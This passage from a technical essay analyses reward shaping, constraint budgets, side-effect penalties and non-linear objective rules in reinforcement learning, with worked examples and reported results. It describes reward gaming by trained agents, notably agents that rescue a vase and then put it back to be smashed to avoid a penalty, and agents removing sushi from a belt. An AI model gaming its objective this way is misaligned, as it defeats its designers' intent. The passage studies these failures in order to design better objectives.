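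Quint and colleagues did use learned multipliers in 12 Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 25, but there they showed the agent the automaton's state instead of shaping the cost. In six of the 12 tasks, agents that saw the state had a higher return and fewer violations over the whole of training. When only violations at the end of training are counted, they did better on both measures in only four tasks. In one box-pushing task, their final violations were 4 per cent of an unconstrained agent's, against 50 per cent without the extra information, but their return was also lower, at 55 per cent against 69. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable return within the same budget, so the informed agents had not reached that best return.

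### Two potentials for the same cost

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested two potentials built from the same kind of automaton. Its method trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid breaking a safety rule. If the task policy proposes an action that would leave the risk too high even if the backup policy took over afterwards, the program uses the backup policy's action instead.

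The test used a 15-by-15 grid, where the agent earns 1 for entering a coloured square. The safety rule specifies what the agent must do after entering one kind of coloured square, such as staying there for another move. In "automated" shaping, a planning algorithm computes the potential for each automaton state, and the potential is higher for states closer to a violation. In "cycle-based" shaping, the potential is the number of steps the automaton needs to return to its initial state.

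Goodall and Belardinelli applied both potentials to RECREG's backup policy and to a simpler agent, QL-λ, which learns a table of values with a fixed penalty of 10 per unit of cost. In their learning curves, automated shaping made RECREG slightly less stable and left it with a worse policy, while QL-λ learned a safe policy that earned no reward. Cycle-based shaping improved RECREG's stability and final policy, and improved both safety and reward for QL-λ. The experiment is therefore evidence against the automated potential, not against shaping costs in general.

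Slow learning is a plausible cause of the collapse of QL-λ. A shifted budget cannot explain it, because an agent with a fixed penalty has no budget. With a matching discount factor and bounded potentials, shaping should not have changed the agent's optimal policy either. For an agent with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting values, and here the penalty of 10 also multiplies the potential. A potential of 0.5 therefore lowers the starting value of every action in a state by 5, five times the reward for a coloured square. The agent may then avoid that state until it has almost stopped exploring.

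Another possible cause for RECREG is that the backup policy learns without discounting until a violation occurs, while the shaping formula contains γ. This mismatch slightly favors staying in states with a high potential, which are the ones near a violation. It cannot be the whole explanation, since cycle-based shaping has the same mismatch and still helped. RECREG's potential is also infinite after a violation, so a program has to substitute a finite number, and the choice may affect the result.

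Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that small changes in the cost or the penalty can upset the balance between task performance and safety in Lagrangian methods such as QL-λ. The finding applies most directly to fixed penalties, since the penalty in QL-λ never changes.

### Whether trained agents keep to their budgets

The same study also compared QL-λ with two methods that work from a budget. PPO-Lagrangian learns a multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits each policy update with the aim of staying within the budget. In the streaming task, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty and pays 1 each time it uses the fast setting. In the bridge task, it crosses a slippery grid without touching lava, and in the Pac-Man task it fetches food without meeting a ghost. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a violation, followed by the average return, over ten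 training runs:

| Task | Budget | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 4% | 2.5% / −22.3 | 1.0% / −25.0 | 4.3% / −23.2 |
| Bridge | 5% | 0.2% / 1.00 | 4.1% / 0 | 1.8% / 0 |
| Pac-Man | 1% | 11.7% / 0.93 | 10.9% / 0.98 | 2.7% / 0.49 |

The fixed penalty was 10 in both the bridge and Pac-Man tasks, yet the risk was 0.2 per cent in one and 11.7 per cent in the other, so a penalty does not specify a level of risk. But the learned multiplier did not reliably produce the level set by the constraint. In the streaming task, PPO-Lagrangian used only a quarter of its budget, and this extra caution meant using the fast setting more. On the bridge it never reached the goal, and in the Pac-Man task it exceeded its budget more than tenfold.

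The settings suggest that the multiplier may have changed too slowly. It started at 10 or 100 and had a step size of 0.01. In the Pac-Man task, the risk exceeded the budget by about 0.1, so the plain update given above would raise the multiplier by 0.001 each time. Going from 10 to 20 would take 10,000 updates, or about 20 million moves at 2,048 moves per update. If the program used that update, the agent was in effect training with a fixed penalty. This cannot fully explain the bridge result, because CPO has no slowly changing multiplier and also earned nothing there.

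Goodall and Belardinelli report a related problem in Safety Gym with the augmented Lagrangian, a variant that adds another penalty term. In one driving task, it reduced the violation rate from 0.084 to 0.044. Their own method reduced the rate to 0.004 but had a lower return (7.6 versus 11.2). They suggest that fluctuating penalties made it harder for the Lagrangian agent to reduce violations.

Because the cost can fluctuate during training, Berducci and Grosu test each new policy before letting it act. They estimate its cost from runs of the previous policy, weighting each run by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, relative to the old one. Suppose the robot's old policy took the short route in 50 of 100 runs and the new one would take it with probability 0.2. Each short run then counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, and the estimated harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program adds a margin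 for chance and accepts the policy only if the total is within the limit. At 95 per cent confidence the total is about 0.23, so the program would reject this policy even though it is the optimal mixture for a limit of 0.2. A policy that takes the short route with probability 0.16 would pass, with a total of about 0.19.

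## Changing the objective itself

Weights and constraint budgets adjust how much each component of the reward counts. A designer can also change what the agent maximises by adding, removing or redefining a component, or by combining the components with something other than a weighted sum. Any of these can change the balance, but they lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, so the designer has to work out the new optimum.

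### Penalties that stay and penalties that come back

Suppose the harmful state on the short route is a room where someone is asleep. The robot has a harm weight of 0.5, and the designer adds a penalty of 2 for entering the room. In one version, the robot never gets the 2 back. In the other, it receives 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 on leaving, which is worth 2 after discounting.

| New term | Entering | Leaving | Short route | Long route |
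|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Penalty kept | −2 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Penalty refunded | −2 | 2.22 | 8.5 | 8.1 |

Only the kept penalty changes the difference between the routes, and it makes the robot take the long way round. The refunded penalty is potential-based shaping with a potential of −2.22 in the room. Methods that convert a bonus into policy-invariant form produce refunds of this kind. A designer can tell the two kinds of penalty apart by adding up the new term, with discounting, over complete runs of several different policies. If the totals differ, the objective has changed, but the balance changes only if the difference is large enough to overturn the existing lead, which is 0.4 here.

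Bonuses can be tested in the same way. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering. The agent earns a score from 0 to 1 for how well its final answer matches the correct one. Its progress in finding the relevant documents, also scored from 0 to 1, adds up to 0.25. A fully correct answer therefore always beats a completely wrong one, but the bonus can reverse any lead smaller than 0.25. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress gets 0.6 in total, while one that scores 0.5 with full progress gets 0.75. To choose the size of the bonus, the researchers tried several sizes on 3,840 saved runs and counted how often each one reversed the order of two answers. This check takes little compute and can be done before training.

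Removing a term has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. The effect of redefining a term can be less obvious. If a programmer changes the harm term from the number of things broken to whether anything broke, a robot that knocks over a vase gets the same penalty as before for the first one it breaks, but no further penalty for breaking more.

### Side-effect penalties

Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the reward for each move

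β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β is a weight. They want the penalty to outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

The baseline can be the state in which the agent started, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted ("inaction"), or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action ("stepwise inaction"). Krakovna and colleagues compare three measures of d:

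- Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. Reachability is 1 for a state the agent is already in and 0 for one it can never get to. With a discount, it shrinks with the number of moves needed.
- Relative reachability looks at every possible state, takes the amount by which the agent has made it harder to reach than it was from the baseline, and averages these losses.
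- Attainable utility does the same with a set of arbitrary reward functions instead of states. It takes the change in the best return available on each, and usually counts gains as well as losses.

None of these penalties telescopes away. In a deterministic environment with either inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing never departs from the baseline, so its total penalty is zero. If the penalty were potential-based, every other policy from the same starting state would also have a total penalty of zero. Because d is never negative, later steps can't cancel an earlier penalty, so the penalty would have to be zero at every step. A penalty that is ever nonzero therefore gives different policies different totals. The same holds for the starting-state baseline if the environment changes only when the agent acts.

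The penalties differ in what they make the agent pay for. Take a run of 20 moves without discounting, and let d be 1 for one particular change:

| What the agent does | Starting state as baseline | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, losses and gains | Refunded (potential-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase on move 5 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks a vase on move 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks a door on move 5, clears it on move 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

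A fixed baseline penalizes the agent at every step for as long as the change lasts, so breaking the vase at the last moment incurs little penalty. The stepwise baseline applies the penalty once, when the change happens.

The stepwise penalty is close to potential-based shaping. If the environment changes only when the agent acts, skipping the last action would have left the agent in its previous state, so the penalty compares the states before and after a move. Let V(s) be the average reachability of all states from s. If gains in reachability cancelled losses, the penalty for each move would be β[V(s) − V(s′)], which is potential-based shaping with Φ = βV and a shaping discount of 1. But the penalty counts only losses, or penalizes gains as well, so later gains can't offset earlier penalties.

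There is one case where the charges do telescope and the penalty still works. Suppose that reachability is undiscounted and nothing happens by chance. Whatever the agent can reach after a move, it could already reach before it, so V can only fall. There are no gains to leave out, and without discounting the charges add up to

β[V(s₀) − V(s_T)]

This equals the permanent loss over the run, and it depends on the policy because the final state keeps its own value of V. In ordinary shaping, a leftover term like this is an error, and the usual fix is to set the final potential to zero. Here that fix would give every policy the same penalty, βV(s₀), so the penalty would no longer affect which policy is optimal.

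Krakovna and colleagues tested all the combinations on small grids, with agents that learn a table of values. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish, but it took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state and the measure was either relative reachability or attainable utility, because the sushi can't be restored once someone eats it. In another grid, the agent earned a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise destroy it. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counted as a side effect, and the agent could stop the penalty by letting the vase break.

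Unreachability failed in a third grid with every baseline. The agent had to push a box out of the way, and the penalty for pushing it into a corner was no larger than for pushing it somewhere recoverable, because both moves were irreversible and d was already at its maximum. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out a gap in that baseline. If a car would crash whenever its driver did nothing, an agent driving it is not penalized for side effects that the crash would also have caused, such as spilt coffee.

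### Rules other than a weighted sum

With a weighted sum, enough task reward always makes up for a given amount of harm. Some designers want to rule out that trade, or stop the agent from completely neglecting one component.

A lexicographic rule ranks policies by the most important component, using the next only to break ties. If harm comes first, the robot's long route ranks first, ending at once second and the short route last. A harm weight of 10 gives the same order for these three policies, but no finite weight matches the rule for every policy that mixes the two routes. A robot that takes the short route once in a thousand runs and the long route otherwise does 0.001 units of harm on average and earns about 8.1 from the task. The lexicographic rule ranks it below a robot that always ends at once, and a weighted sum would do the same only if the harm weight exceeded 8,100. If the robot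 took the short route once in a million runs, the weight would have to exceed 8.1 million. A drawback of the rule is that when every useful policy carries some tiny risk of harm, the agent minimises that risk and the task hardly affects what it does.

A threshold rule counts how many components reach a set level. Say the task return should be at least 8 and harm at most 0.2. The long route meets both thresholds, and the other two options meet one each. A robot that mixes the routes meets both until it takes the short route more than a fifth of the time, and then drops to one. A weighted sum changes gradually along the same mixtures, without such a jump. (Maximising one component subject to a threshold on another gives a constraint budget.)

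Worst-term maximisation ranks policies by their lowest component. Suppose a delivery robot serves two hospital wards, with returns of (6, 2) if it favours the first ward and (2, 6) if it favours the second. The worst term is 2 either way. Choosing between these policies with a fair coin gives (4, 4) on average, which raises the worst term to 4. A weighted sum that ranked the two policies equally would give the coin toss the same value as each of them. Worst-term maximisation needs components on comparable scales, though. The two-route robot's harm return is never above zero and its task return is never below zero, so harm is always the worst term, and the rule ranks finishing the task harmlessly the same as giving up.

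Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) that these are instances of a general limit. A scalar Markov reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. If a rule ranks policies by their return vectors, and some scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the original components also gives that ranking. So if no weighted sum can reproduce a rule, no scalar Markov reward can either. This rules out lexicographic, threshold and worst-term rules, except in degenerate cases such as the two-route robot's, where one component is always the lowest.

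The theorem is about reproducing the whole ranking of policies. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, some scalar reward always achieves this, but finding it may require knowing the policy in advance. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter standard because training often stops short of the optimum.

They also prove a different limit for tasks that depend on what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. They place side-effect penalties in the same class. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task, because somebody could in principle list the states from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward can express it in all environments, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no real difference. A relative reachability penalty avoids this limit because its values are recalculated from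 what the agent has learnt about its environment.

### Is scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) conjecture that an agent that maximises a reward in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities we associate with intelligence. They use a scalar reward, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They prefer a general method to methods designed specifically for multiple objectives, because a solution to the general problem also covers its special cases.

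Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last argument. They argue that the method for vectors is the general one because a scalar is a vector with one component. They cite lexicographic preferences and trade-offs in a concave part of the Pareto front, which cannot be selected by any choice of weights. They also argue, on practical grounds, that an agent that keeps the components separate can learn policies for several sets of priorities at once and switch when the priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the total cannot recover the components. They think building general intelligence on a scalar reward carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

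Silver and colleagues' claim does not hold for risk, at least with Markov rewards. Many people would rather have a certain return of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing. The standard model of this preference applies a concave function to the return, so that each further unit adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces such a transformed return on all conceivable runs. The only order-preserving changes a Markov reward can make to the return are rescaling it and adding a constant.

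Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They describe a goal as preferences between lotteries over histories and start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Two of these require the preferences to cover every pair of lotteries and never form a cycle. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under independence, if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

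These four axioms guarantee a scalar reward, but it may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to make the reward depend only on the latest step. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with this kind of discounting represents them.

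The lexicographic robot violates continuity. It ranks ending at once below the long route and above the short one, but no gamble between the two routes ranks equal to ending at once. Any gamble that includes the short route does some harm and so ranks below ending at once, while a gamble that never includes it is just the long route. A constraint on average harm violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. In the robot's case, with a harm budget of 0.2, the long route is better than the short one because the short one exceeds the budget. Suppose each route is replaced with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of that route and a 90 per cent chance of the long one. The preference then reverses, because the gamble with the short route does only 0.1 units of harm on average and earns 8.19, against 8.1 for the other.

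Part of the disagreement disappears once a designer specifies when the rule applies. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between applying the rule to each run before averaging and applying it to the average returns. Under the first reading, the hospital robot's coin toss is worth 2, because one ward does badly in every run. The designer can reward the robot with the lower of its two totals at the end of each run and include the totals so far in the state. This reward is a scalar, so the defenders of scalar reward are right about this case, provided the agent can remember the totals. Under the second reading, the coin toss is worth 4, and no scalar reward can reproduce that even with perfect memory, because the expected reward of a coin toss is always the average of its two outcomes.

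It seems too strong to dismiss preferences that break the axioms as irrational and hardly goals at all. A cap on a factory's average emissions, for example, breaks independence, but it is an ordinary thing to want. None of this refutes the main conjecture of Silver and colleagues, which is about the abilities an agent would acquire, not whether one number can express every trade-off.

### Shaping under a non-linear rule

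The argument that shaping cannot change the balance depends on adding the terms together to form the objective. If the objective instead scores each policy by its worst term, shaping the terms separately can change which policy on the Pareto front is chosen, although Mannion and colleagues proved that the same policies stay on the front.

Suppose the hospital robot has two policies, A with returns (3, 3) and B with returns (6, 2). The designer gives the second component a potential of −2 at the start and zero elsewhere, which adds 2 to every policy's second return.

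| | A | B | Higher worst term | B's lead in the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shaping | (3, 3) | (6, 2) | A, 3 to 2 | 2 |
| After shaping | (3, 5) | (6, 4) | B, 4 to 3 | 2 |

The potential meets all the conditions of the invariance proof. Neither policy dominates the other before or after, and an agent that maximises the sum prefers B by 2 in both cases. But the worst-term agent switches from A to B. Any addition of more than 1 to the second return is enough. (If the agent may also mix the two policies and the rule applies to averages, its best choice after shaping is to use each half the time, for 4.5 on both components. Before shaping, it was A alone.)

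The invariance result holds for weighted sums and lexicographic rules, but not for every way of combining objectives. Lexicographic rules compare each component only with the same component under another policy, so a shift that is equal for all policies cancels. Worst-term rules compare different components with each other, and threshold rules compare a component with a fixed number, so a shift can change the result of both.

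The same problem can arise with a single objective if the agent applies a non-linear function to its return. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues discuss agents that should stop once they have enough reward, for example by maximising −|ω − G|, where G is the return and ω is the target. If ω is 5 and two policies return 5 and 8, the agent picks the first. A shaping potential of 3 at the start state lowers the returns to 2 and 5, so the agent picks the second, whose true return overshoots the target by 3. Vamplew and colleagues warn that shaping may alter the optimal policy under such functions and suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective.

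The remedy is to apply the rule to the unshaped returns. Skalse and Abate sketch a way to train on any smooth rule U(J₁, …, Jₖ), by moving the policy in the direction that increases U fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is

Σᵢ (∂U/∂Jᵢ) × (gradient of Jᵢ)

At each moment, then, the agent trains on a weighted sum, with weights that depend on its current returns. A potential adds a constant to each Jᵢ, which changes the weights but not the gradients of the Jᵢ. For policy A after shaping, a smooth version of the worst-term rule would put nearly all the weight on the first component, although the two unshaped returns are equal. If the program computes the weights from unshaped returns and uses the shaped rewards only to estimate the gradients, the potential can speed up learning without affecting the choice of policy.

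### Checking what the new objective selects

The vase experiment shows why a designer has to check a new objective. The penalty had a sensible purpose, but the agent still learned to break the vase after rescuing it.

Krakovna and colleagues could see this because each of their grids has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer really wanted. They also used that score to choose the weight β, trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty and keeping the best. Designers of real applications have no such score. If they did, they wouldn't need a general penalty. The published results show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight, and a designer who has to guess the weight may do worse.

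The designer can compare the trained policy's return vector with those of a few simple alternatives, including doing nothing. If the trained policy scores higher than an alternative under the new objective but does worse on the outcomes the designer cares about, the objective is wrong.

Wang and colleagues automated a check of this kind for reward functions written by language models. A common fault was a small bonus that the agent could collect on every move. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per move is worth up to 2, twice as much as reaching a goal worth 1. Their program flags a reward function if the average reward is above 0.5 while the agent completes the task in fewer than a fifth of its runs. A language model then revises the function. On a task where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3 per cent without any added reward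 and 97.6 per cent with this method. Much of the improvement seems to come from describing the typical faults to the language model, whether or not the program had detected them. The check also needs an independent measure of success. On simulated running tasks, which have none, it flagged sound reward functions.
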